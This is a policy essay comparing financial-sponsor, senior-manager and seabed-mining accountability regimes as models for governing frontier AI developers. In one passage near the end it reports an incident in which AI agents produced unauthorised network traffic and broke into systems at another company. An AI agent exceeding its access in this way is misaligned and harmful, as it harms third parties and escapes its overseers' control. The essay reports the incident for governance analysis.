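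A policy statement from HM Treasury (2025) began the reform that August, and the consultation paper followed in February 2026. The government then put its proposals into the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which it introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May. Under the bill, an authorised firm would need specific permission to act as a principal, and the FCA could alter or withdraw that permission (Simmons & Simmons, *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*, 2026). At the bill's second reading, the minister said the FCA would have to check that a firm "is up to the job" (speech reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*).

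The power to withdraw a principal's permission to have representatives may matter more than the test for granting it. The FCA could withdraw a bad principal's permission while leaving the rest of its business open, which is a much easier decision than closing the whole firm. A principal that acted without permission would be in breach, but its representative would not be trading unlawfully merely for that reason. HM Treasury prefers this because a representative who has met the other conditions, such as a kitchen fitter, shouldn't be breaking the law because the principal failed to get permission.

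The bill would also let the ombudsman decide a complaint directly against a representative when the principal cannot be held responsible. This would give the customer someone to claim against, though a small firm may not have the money to pay. The FCA could require each principal to name a senior manager who is accountable for overseeing its representatives.

None of this was law by late November 2026, when a House of Commons committee was considering amendments to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

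*Response to HM Treasury's Consultation on the Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026), by the campaign group Transparency Task Force, supports the new permission but warns that parts of the reform could make oversight look stronger without strengthening it. The treatment of existing principals gives this concern some support. The consultation paper proposed letting them keep their position without applying, and the bill allows the FCA to give them permission during a transition without full applications. The firms that produced the worrying figures would then face the new test only if the FCA sought them out. The government argues that making 2,400 firms apply at once would disrupt 34,000 businesses, most of which have presumably done nothing wrong. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason for anyone designing a new sponsor system to test sponsors at the start, which is far easier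 than testing them once thousands of businesses depend on them.

The same bill would let some early-stage firms start without a principal. The FCA could give them a provisional licence to do limited work for up to two years under its close supervision. After that, they would need full authorisation or have to wind down. The FCA would have more firms to watch, but it would know who they were from the first day.

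### Sponsors for companies that sell shares

A company that wants a main London listing for its ordinary shares must appoint a sponsor, usually an investment bank or a specialist adviser. It needs a sponsor again for certain later steps, such as a reverse takeover, in which a listed company buys a business so large that it in effect becomes a different company. The sponsor guides the company through the rules and makes a declaration to the FCA. When a company first applies, the sponsor declares that after due and careful enquiry it reasonably believes the company meets the requirements, and that the directors have set up procedures for meeting their continuing duties and judging the company's finances.

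AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, instead uses a nominated adviser, or "nomad", which declares to the Exchange that the company is appropriate for the market. Unlike a listing sponsor, which a company needs only for particular steps, a company on AIM must have a nomad at all times. A nomad that loses faith in its client can seriously damage it by resigning, because the Exchange then suspends trading in the shares and removes the company from the market if it has no replacement within a month.

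| | Principal | Listing sponsor | Nominated adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it declares | That it accepts responsibility for the representative's agreed business | That it reasonably believes the company meets the listing requirements | That the company is appropriate for AIM |
| To whom it owes duties | The FCA, and customers with a claim arising from the agreed business | The FCA for its work as sponsor, and its client under their contract | The Exchange for its work as nomad, and its client under their contract |
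| Who licenses it | The FCA, though not yet for this role in particular | The FCA, which keeps a list of approved sponsors | The London Stock Exchange |
| Who pays it | Often the representative, through fees or a share of its income | The company it examines | The company it examines |

The people who buy the shares don't appear in the second or third column. They benefit if the sponsor does its work well, but they don't hire it, and the rules on sponsors and nomads don't make it their guarantor. AIM adds a complication because the Exchange earns fees from the companies on its market. The Exchange has good reason to keep out frauds, which would put investors off, but less reason to keep out companies that are merely doubtful.

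### Hong Kong fines four banks

Hong Kong provides the clearest example of a regulator punishing famous sponsors. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the public regulator of its financial markets, licenses sponsors. In March 2019 the SFC fined four banking groups a total of HK$786.7 million, then about US$100 million, for poor checks on companies whose listings they had sponsored. UBS was fined HK$375 million, Morgan Stanley HK$224 million, Merrill Lynch HK$128 million and Standard Chartered HK$59.7 million.

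UBS and Standard Chartered had sponsored China Forestry, which listed on the exchange in December 2009. Trading in its shares stopped about thirteen months later, after its auditor reported irregularities in the books. The SFC found that the sponsors had not adequately checked the company's forests, its rights to them, its insurance or its customers.

UBS, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch sponsored Tianhe Chemicals, which joined the exchange in June 2014. A sponsor is supposed to interview a company's customers independently to check that its sales are genuine. The SFC found that the banks had left much of the arranging of these interviews to Tianhe and had failed to follow up warning signs. In one interview, a person supposedly representing the largest customer refused to show an identity card or a business card. The listing still went ahead, even though all three banks had large compliance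 departments.

UBS's fine also covered a third listing, and the SFC barred the bank's Hong Kong securities arm from sponsoring any listing for a year. It also imposed a two-year licence suspension on the banker who had supervised the China Forestry work. A bank the size of UBS can easily absorb a fine worth about US$48 million. It may well have suffered more from losing a year of sponsor work while competitors could tell clients why.

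The fines went to the government, as is normal for a disciplinary penalty, so they did not compensate investors for the harm. They also came more than nine years after China Forestry's listing. By then the bankers had long since received their bonuses for that work, and some would have left their firms.

### When a paid sponsor turns a client away

Imagine a sponsor that strongly suspects a client's accounts are false. It can sign the declaration or refuse. If it cares only about money, it will refuse when:

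chance of being caught × penalty > fee + future business lost

The left side is the expected cost of signing, and the right side is the certain cost of refusing, since the client will take its fee and its next few transactions to another sponsor. The numbers below are invented. In each case the fee is £3 million and the future business is worth another £2 million, so the sponsor gives up £5 million by refusing.

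| Invented case | Chance of being caught | Most the sponsor can lose | Expected cost of signing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest penalty | 10% | £20 million | £2 million | Signs |
| Higher penalty | 10% | £80 million | £8 million | Refuses |
| Higher penalty, but the law caps liability at £30 million | 10% | £30 million | £3 million | Signs |
| Sponsor must pay for £1 billion of harm but has only £40 million | 10% | £40 million | £4 million | Signs |

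Raising the penalty works in the second case, where the sponsor is rich enough to pay it. A cap on the penalty can cancel that effect, and one below £50 million would leave this sponsor willing to sign. Supporters of caps usually argue that no sensible firm would take the work without one, which may be true.

The last case is the most troubling because the sponsor still signs, even though the public could lose 200 times what the sponsor gains and the law makes the sponsor liable for the whole loss. Raising the penalty to £10 billion wouldn't change its decision, because it can't lose more than it has. To make it refuse, the state would have to raise the chance of catching it above 12.5 per cent or require it to hold more than £50 million of its own money. Compulsory insurance would help victims get compensated, but it would make the sponsor more careful only if the insurer watched it closely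 and charged bad sponsors more.

Delay weakens all these penalties. If the sponsor discounts future money by 7 per cent a year, a fine ten years away counts for about half its face value. In the second case, the expected cost would fall from £8 million to about £4 million, and the sponsor would sign after all.

In practice, sponsors rarely know that a client is a fraud. More often they notice something odd and have to decide whether to spend another month investigating. The incentive is much the same, since investigating costs money and might uncover a problem that loses them the fee. This is a good argument for punishing bad checks in themselves, as the SFC did, without having to show that the banks knew anything was wrong.

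### Whether a good name is enough

Critics of paid sponsors focus first on the fee, because a sponsor loses income when it turns clients away and may gain some if it is known to be lenient. Appointed representatives raise the same problem. The Financial Services Consumer Panel points out that a representative can earn more from its regulated work than its principal does, which increases the risk of conflict and harm. The principal may then be slow to discipline a business it depends on for income. The FCA has also seen personal relationships lead principals to check the people they recruit less rigorously.

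Defenders reply that one client's fee is worth little to a sponsor compared with its licence and reputation, which bring in all its other fees. Some evidence supports this. According to the Financial Reporter column, written from an underwriter's perspective, networks with strong supervision and regular file reviews have better claims records, so care can pay for itself. Failures are also much easier to see than successes. A bank that declines to sponsor a dubious company leaves no public record, so Hong Kong's penalties don't show how many other frauds its sponsors kept out.

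But the three banks that sponsored Tianhe didn't insist on seeing a business card, even though they had plenty of reputation to lose. This may be partly because the fee benefits the team working on the deal, while any damage to the bank's reputation is shared by the whole bank.

The defenders' argument also depends on how many clients the sponsor has. Suppose a sponsor that gets caught loses its licence and all its future business. If it has 100 equally valuable clients, it loses a hundredth of that business by refusing one, so refusing is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is above 1 per cent. With only five clients, it loses a fifth, and the chance has to be above 20 per cent. A sponsor for the five to ten American frontier developers would be close to the five-client case even if it signed up all of them. The same calculation would apply to a private verifier that depended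 on developers' fees.

A regulator could change the sponsor's incentives by choosing the sponsor itself and making the developer pay whatever the verdict. The sponsor could then refuse to vouch for the developer without losing its fee, and without losing future work if the regulator also decided on the next appointment. British finance already has a version of this. The FCA can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", and can appoint the expert itself while the firm pays. Four such reviews of principals in asset management were under way in the year to March 2023.

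## Named managers who answer personally in finance

When a regulator fines a bank, the shareholders pay, and the people who made the bad decision may lose nothing. Since March 2016, British law has therefore required banks to have accountable managers, named individuals who answer personally for a stated part of the business. This system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, has covered insurers since the end of 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019.

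The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The Authority, the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are safe and sound, runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

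### Approval, the statement and the map

A bank must get approval from the PRA, the FCA or both before anyone becomes its chief executive, head of finance or chair. The regulators judge whether the candidate is "fit and proper" for that particular job, so approval to run a bank's finances doesn't let someone run its technology.

Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities listing the duties they answer for. The regulators require every firm of a given type to assign certain duties to somebody, such as responsibility for the firm's culture, its treatment of whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers. The firm then draws up a responsibilities map showing who manages what and who reports to whom. A supervisor can use the map to look for duties that nobody has, or that two people each think belong to the other. The board stays responsible for the firm as a whole.

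The "certification" in the regime's name applies to less senior staff who could do serious damage, such as traders who take large risks. The firm checks these staff itself and issues each one a certificate, which it must renew every year. They don't need the regulators' approval.

### Who has to prove what

Under the current law, *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a person can be held accountable as a senior manager for a firm's failure only if four things are true: the person was a senior manager, the firm broke a relevant requirement, the person was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so, and the person didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

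The regulator also has to prove the fourth point. In the version that took effect in March 2016, managers had to show they had taken reasonable steps. Within months, Parliament made the failure to take such steps part of the offence, in a section that Better Regulation's *Misconduct* (2016) reproduces.

Suppose the same law covered our cable car company, and its head of maintenance had "inspecting the cable" in her statement. The cable snaps, and nobody can find the records of the spring inspection. If she has the burden of proof, she loses because she can't show what she did. The regulator would probably lose if it had the burden instead, because it can't show what she failed to do. Putting the burden on managers gives them a strong reason to keep records of everything, even trivial things. Putting it on the regulator is fairer to a careful manager who keeps poor records, but it makes cases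 harder to win.

The second condition matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy this approach for AI. A manager answers for the firm's breach of a requirement, so if a frontier developer has few binding duties, naming its managers gives a regulator very little to hold them to.

### TSB moves to a new computer system

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would design, build and run that version with help from subcontractors.

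According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined the bank. His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. He also managed the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

TSB originally planned to switch over in November 2017. In September it postponed the move, and Abarca was instrumental in that decision. Almost a month before the board approved the new plan, TSB announced that it would switch over in early 2018. The work soon fell behind that plan too, and TSB departed from some of its own testing principles to stay on schedule. The few services that went live early all had problems.

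On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations that SABIS had received, or expected to receive, from its main subcontractors. In the memo recommending the move, Abarca then signed a statement that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied TSB could rely on its letter. He covered this in one paragraph and didn't attach the letter, which was also missing from the board's papers.

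TSB moved its customers' data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had technology problems. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

The PRA penalised Abarca for failing to get enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform, not for choosing bad software. The confirmations were partly expectations about the future rather than reports of finished work, and he hadn't checked whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' promises critically. He also didn't make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong. In April 2023, five years after the migration, the PRA fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because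 he settled. According to a PRA news release, TSB had already paid the PRA and the FCA £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much.

The PRA brought the case under one of its conduct rules, which has much the same "reasonable steps" test as the statute. The underlying breach was of the outsourcing rules. The statement of responsibilities helped the PRA afterwards, since Abarca could hardly argue that the migration was somebody else's job. It was less useful beforehand, since he had already been answerable for the bank's technology under the regime for two years when he signed that paragraph.

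### How much the regime has changed

The PRA's evaluation is the main official evidence on the regime. About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour, and 94 per cent of the senior managers who took part saw positive changes. Supervisors said they used the regime to settle who was responsible for new risks. But the PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent cuts in bankers' pay after failures, and firms made limited use of the system for reporting misconduct.

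Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered 120 firms, fewer than a tenth of those the PRA regulated. I would worry more about who conducted the survey than about how few firms it covered.

The PRA asked firms it supervises whether one of its own policies worked, and it had no similar firms outside the regime for comparison.

Penalties have been rare. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,430 in 2018, according to GRIP's *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime working?*. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* counted his as the only enforcement action from 64 FCA investigations, while Lawther (2022), in *65% of SMCR investigations still open*, counted two penalties.

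Later figures come from the FCA's *Reference Case Number: FOI11771*, its reply to a freedom of information request in November 2024. Of the senior manager cases it had closed since the start of 2022, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. It had banned nobody. It had opened 12 such cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one so far in 2024. The 23 still open were a small share of the FCA's work. It had 336 investigations into individuals open that March, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024).

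Supporters can say that managers now take reasonable steps, so there is little to punish, and that the PRA always meant the regime to be used more by supervisors than by enforcement lawyers. Critics can say that the cases are too hard to prove and that managers know it. The figures fit both accounts. They suggest that the likelihood of a fine can't be the main reason managers fear the regime, though several years under investigation would be unpleasant even for a manager who is eventually cleared.

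### Cutting the paperwork in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and the regulators set out to halve the regime's burden on firms. Most of the first changes took effect in April 2026, with others following in July and September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas before it had to obtain approval within that time. Firms also get longer to report changes in responsibilities, and ending overlapping certificates should cut the number of certified roles by about 15 per cent (FCA, 2026).

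The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. In its consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the Treasury plans to take the certification rules out of statute and let the regulators write lighter ones. Large firms had reported doing thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities would also move from statute to the regulators' rules, because firms had to update the statements for trivial changes such as temporary cover.

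The regulators could also let firms fill some senior posts after doing their own checks, notifying the regulators instead of seeking prior approval. These managers would still be personally accountable. A minority of respondents warned that a firm might then appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its group headquarters, a reasonable worry for any company with a powerful parent. Several firms also complained that personal accountability deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. A country that tried to license AI developers this way might hear the same complaint from American researchers.

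After ten years, then, the government wants to keep named managers at the top and to cut the routine checks and forms around them.

### Registering the people behind trading algorithms

FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, has a rule that comes closer to naming a person behind a piece of software. From January 2017, under its *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016), anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy had to pass an exam and register as a securities trader. So did anyone who supervised that work from day to day.

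The rule covers programs that generate or route orders for shares and some bonds. It excludes programs that only suggest trades to a human or only pass whole orders to a market. FINRA wanted firms to identify at least one person who understood both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the program would make money and comply with the rules.

Suppose a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that codes it as an algorithm. Both must register, but a junior developer on the team normally doesn't have to. If the firm hires an outside company to build the algorithm, the employee who directs that company must register. If the firm buys one off the shelf, it has no designer to register, but a registered person must still monitor how the algorithm performs. The firm is always responsible for what the algorithm does.

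AI systems that write code could be treated like outside developers. An employee who directs an AI agent to build a training program is much like one who directs a contractor, and the firm couldn't say that nobody designed the program. The National Law Review published a similar proposal by lawyers in 2026, under which a senior individual would answer for each highly autonomous system. That person would have the authority to pause the system and understand it well enough to know when to do so.

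FINRA's rule is narrower than the British one, though. Its exam is meant to give people a basic familiarity with their firm's regulatory obligations, and passing it doesn't show that someone can build safe software. The designer of a trading strategy can also read its logic in the code, whereas nobody writes a frontier model's behaviour line by line, so the person who registers for a model may understand it much less well.

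### A name on every AI decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning a named person to every consequential decision about frontier AI. It appeared in October, a month after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome that promise but object that such evaluators can't stop anything.

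Under the proposal, a developer would write a record before it acts. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would later add what happened. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that includes the decision-maker's name but omits the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object safely.

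A model's release follows perhaps hundreds of earlier decisions, so the record would also cover choices such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Each AI agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date.

The supervisor would be an independent team inside each developer. A pooled fund would pay the team, so that no developer paid its own supervisors directly. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could also halt a short published list of actions:

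- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing

The person with this power to order a stop wouldn't report to the chief executive. A third measure would have developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long its independent checks took.

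Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish these arrangements for now. The power to impose a stop would come later, by contract, but they accept that a developer could withdraw from a contract if a stop were expensive. They therefore expect lasting oversight to need a law, including licensing.

### Scapegoats and paperwork

One objection is that a company will use the named person as a scapegoat. If a model causes harm, the company dismisses the executive whose name is on the record but leaves in place the pressures that led to the decision. A named person who fears this may also choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients.

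The authors reply that a review should judge the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left critics alone. Someone who did all that would have a defence even if the result was terrible. The authors concede that this only reduces the problem, and that some failures won't be traceable to one person.

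The British experience partly supports their reply. The PRA examined the steps Abarca took, and it fined the bank far more than it fined him, so his penalty didn't let his employer off. The 28 cases that closed without formal action also don't suggest a regulator looking for people to blame. But the PRA investigated Abarca because the migration had failed. If the platform had happened to work, probably nobody would have looked into his unattached letter. Reviews that start only after disasters will always lean towards judging outcomes, whatever their official test.

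Critics can also say that the record will become paperwork. The paper agrees with much of this complaint. It describes a name as "decoration" if the record can't lead to any consequence, and it asks each developer to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. It also asks for proof that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, or an admission that nobody has.

This is a weaker reply than the one about scapegoats. A named, senior person signed Abarca's paragraph before the decision, and it was still nearly worthless. A challenger with no stake in the timetable might have asked to see the letter, so requiring a prior challenge is probably more useful than requiring a signature. Firms had to produce thousands of the British certificates, and many came to regard them as a formality. The same could easily happen if a frontier developer had to keep a record for every consequential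 decision. It would be safer to start with a few decisions, such as beginning a large training run, giving a new model to staff, releasing it, and closing the investigation of an incident.

The last of these might have mattered in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then, agents had broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. A named person who had to give written reasons for treating the traffic as minor might have investigated further. This is only a guess, since the engineers may have had no way to recognise what they were seeing.

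The paper's evidence doesn't settle the matter. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from referees to flight recorders, but its authors chose the examples and acknowledge that the theories they cite don't show that their measures would work. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Personal penalties would also need thought, because an executive with shares in a frontier developer could easily pay a fine of £81,620. At the other extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes prison terms. Prior approval is a middle option. A regulator that must approve a person for a senior job can also refuse or withdraw that approval, and losing the right to work at any frontier developer would hurt even someone too rich to be hurt by a fine.

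## Seabed mining requires both a sponsoring state and an international regulator

A company that wants to mine the deep seabed beyond any country's waters needs a state to sponsor it and a contract from the International Seabed Authority, the regulator. The sponsoring state is responsible for its own carelessness, but not for everything the company does. It therefore takes on less responsibility than a British firm does for an appointed representative.

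### How a company gets a contract

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, the international seabed is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages it on mankind's behalf. Companies mostly want its nodules, lumps that form over millions of years and contain manganese, cobalt, copper and nickel. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the Convention requires each company to find a sponsoring state that will use its own law to make the company comply.

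A company first asks its home government for a certificate of sponsorship, in which the state declares that it "assumes responsibility" under the Convention. The government may refuse. If another country or its nationals effectively control the company, that country must sponsor it too. The company then sends the Authority a plan of work and an assessment of the likely environmental damage. A commission of experts reviews the application before the Authority's council decides. If the council approves, the company and the Authority sign a contract. The sponsor doesn't sign the contract but must see that the company keeps to it.

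The system also takes half of the areas that applicants propose and reserves them for the Authority and developing countries. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). All are for exploration, which means searching for minerals and testing equipment. The Authority has not yet agreed the rules for commercial mining.

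### What Nauru wanted to know

In 2008 the Pacific island states of Nauru and Tonga sponsored applications from the companies Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML). Nauru then began to worry about what sponsorship could cost. A country with a mine on its own land generally risks only what it already has, such as its natural environment, but Nauru told the Authority in 2010 that a seabed sponsor might face "losing more than it actually has".

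The Authority's council put three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), about a sponsor's duties, its liability and the measures it must take. The judges answered unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion that remains the main guide to a sponsor's obligations.

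The sponsor's central duty is due diligence, which means making its best efforts to ensure that the company obeys the rules. It doesn't have to succeed every time. If a state sponsored our cable car company on these terms, it would have to require inspections by law and have officials enforce that law, but it wouldn't be in breach merely because a cable snapped. The standard is higher for riskier activities, so a sponsor must do more when the company is mining than when it is exploring. The standard can also rise as scientists learn more.

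The Chamber insisted that the sponsoring state adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures. A private agreement between the state and the company isn't enough, because it may be secret and outsiders can't use it to hold the state to its promises.

Sponsors also have direct duties. They must help the Authority control mining, take precautions before the science is certain, follow the best environmental practices, cooperate in monitoring environmental effects and give victims a way to claim compensation. If the company hasn't guaranteed that it can carry out an emergency order, the sponsor must either make it provide a guarantee or help the Authority take the emergency measures.

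### Who pays for the damage

Under the opinion, a sponsor is liable only if it failed in its duties and that failure caused the damage. The causal link cannot be presumed. A sponsor is exempt from liability if it took all "necessary and appropriate measures" to make the company comply, but this defence doesn't excuse a breach of the sponsor's direct duties.

Suppose a company breaks the rules, does 500 million of damage and has only 50 million. These invented figures show how the loss would fall, assuming that the sponsor has met its direct duties and can afford to pay:

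| What the sponsor did | Company pays | Sponsor pays | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed suitable laws and enforced them | 50 million | Nothing | 450 million |
| Neglected enforcement, and proper enforcement would have prevented the damage | 50 million | 450 million | Nothing |
| Neglected enforcement, but the damage would have happened anyway | 50 million | Nothing | 450 million |

Some states argued that the sponsor should pay for any damage the company can't cover. The Chamber found that the Convention does not allow for this and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for damage left uncompensated.

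The exemption is sensible because it lets a state protect itself from liability by regulating well. It also keeps sponsorship open to poor countries, which the Convention is meant to include and which could hardly promise to cover unlimited losses. But when the sponsor has done its job, victims have to rely on the company's own money. Anyone who copied this arrangement for AI would need to decide in advance who covers losses the company can't pay. One possibility is to make developers pay into a fund before they start.

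### Sponsors of convenience

The judges also considered whether developing countries should have lighter duties. They thought that if so, companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poor ones for more lenient supervision. They warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that recalls the flags of convenience shipowners use when they register vessels in lenient countries. The general duties and liability rules are therefore the same for every sponsor. The main exception is the duty of precaution, which states apply "according to their capabilities".

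This is a good rule, but the system does little to check a sponsor before a company starts work. A sponsor needs laws to meet its duty of due diligence, but they don't have to exist when the Authority signs the contract. Each state also chooses its own measures. Someone can challenge an unreasonable choice before the Chamber, but a lenient sponsor might go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

A company that uses an area reserved for developing countries must be under the effective control of its sponsoring state. This requirement could make it harder to shop for a sponsor, depending on what "effective control" means. Yet Nauru had told the Authority that countries like itself lacked the money and skills for seabed mining and had to bring in private firms. If control means deciding what the company does, a small state will rarely have it over a foreign mining firm's subsidiary, but almost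 any subsidiary would pass if it only has to be registered in the state and subject to its law.

### The Metals Company goes to Washington

NORI and TOML are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm listed on Nasdaq. In November 2024, TMC still planned to submit a mining application backed by its sponsor, Nauru (PINA, *TMC sets June 2025 for Nauru-backed seafloor mining application*, 2024). Instead, it applied to the American government in April 2025, the same month President Trump ordered agencies to speed up deep-sea mining permits.

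The United States doesn't belong to the Authority and regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license Americans and American companies to mine there. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the law was meant as a stopgap while countries negotiated the Convention. TMC could apply through an American subsidiary, TMC USA, without sponsorship from Nauru or Tonga.

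In January 2026 NOAA began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. TMC USA did so the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of that area overlap with seabed that NORI and TOML may explore under their contracts with the Authority. All three companies belong to the same corporate group, which was now pursuing some of the same seabed under both US law and the Authority's rules.

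After TMC turned to Washington, the Authority had asked its technical committee to look into possible breaches of certain contracts. NORI's contract was due for renewal in July 2026, and Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that in June NORI asked the tribunal to stop the Authority from cancelling it. TOML also brought a case, and in July the Chamber made temporary orders in both. According to a TMC press release (2026), the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and give the companies enough information to answer its inquiry. The orders did not decide whether the companies had broken their contracts.

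Later that month the Authority extended the disputed contract but put off the mining rules (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). Nauru, which some reports now call Naoero, declared its support for fair seabed governance (PINA, *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract*, 2026).

### Still waiting for an American permit

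TMC doesn't yet have American permission to mine. NOAA found in the spring that the combined application was complete enough to go forward, and in May it certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. The headline of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) calls this a licence, but the article explains that NOAA must complete an environmental study before deciding whether to issue one.

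Conservation groups sued NOAA in September for certifying an exploration application. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency released none of the relevant material, including studies of the effects, for public review.

Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November that NOAA expected to decide on the combined application for a licence and permit by mid-December. According to the quarterly update from TMC (2026), NOAA would decide only whether to certify that the company has the money and technical ability for the work and that its plan meets the law. NOAA had moved the date from the end of October to allow time to read more than 1,600 public comments. TMC expects to have the permit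 before it commissions its collection system at sea, planned for the last quarter of 2027. Earlier in the year it had expected the whole process to finish by March 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

The American route therefore has some real checks, including a financial test and an environmental study, and people whose legal interests the mining may harm can sue. But a single national agency decides whether to allow mining on a seabed that the Convention treats as belonging to everyone.

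### Why the sponsor couldn't stop it

TMC can fairly complain that the Authority has spent years failing to produce mining rules. The company says that NORI and TOML have together spent hundreds of millions of dollars expecting a fair system. Opponents of mining can answer that delaying is a reasonable decision. More than 45 states now want a moratorium until scientists understand the effects on the sea, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). Either way, a regulator that neither approves nor refuses mining gives an impatient company a reason to seek permission elsewhere.

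The judges in 2011 worried that companies from rich countries would use poor ones as sponsors to avoid stricter rules. TMC instead went to a rich country outside the system, where the rule that all sponsors have the same duties doesn't apply. No one has mined commercially under Nauru's or Tonga's sponsorship, so it is too early to call either a sponsor of convenience.

Nauru's position also shows how little a sponsor controls when it sponsors only one part of a group. Nauru has to supervise NORI, but TMC USA is a separate company it doesn't sponsor. Nauru could threaten to withdraw its sponsorship, since a company needs a sponsor for as long as it has a contract. But if it did withdraw, Nauru would lose its place in the project while TMC carried on with its American application.

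The Convention's members still have some influence. Legal 500 warns that companies mining under American permission face legal risks in other countries whose laws implement the Convention. Even so, three more companies have applied to NOAA for exploration licences, and nine are reportedly in talks with the administration.

### Certifying states for AI

Two published proposals would make states answerable for the AI developers on their territory. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies, based on whether each state's oversight of AI met international standards. Other states could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

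*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes tying imports of advanced chips to domestic AI regulation. Each country would have its own rules for frontier developers, which could grow to include government approval before a large training run, audits of data centres and a further decision before release. An international AI agency would certify these national systems, and a country without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades to build.

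In the seabed system, a state vouches for a company and the Authority decides whether to give the company a contract. Both AI proposals reverse this order by having the international body vouch for the state, which then regulates its own companies.

The seabed record supports that change, because the Authority can sign a contract before the sponsor has any suitable laws. A certifier could check that the sponsor has those laws, and officials able to enforce them, before the first large training run. It could also refuse a certificate to a country hoping to attract data centres with weak rules.

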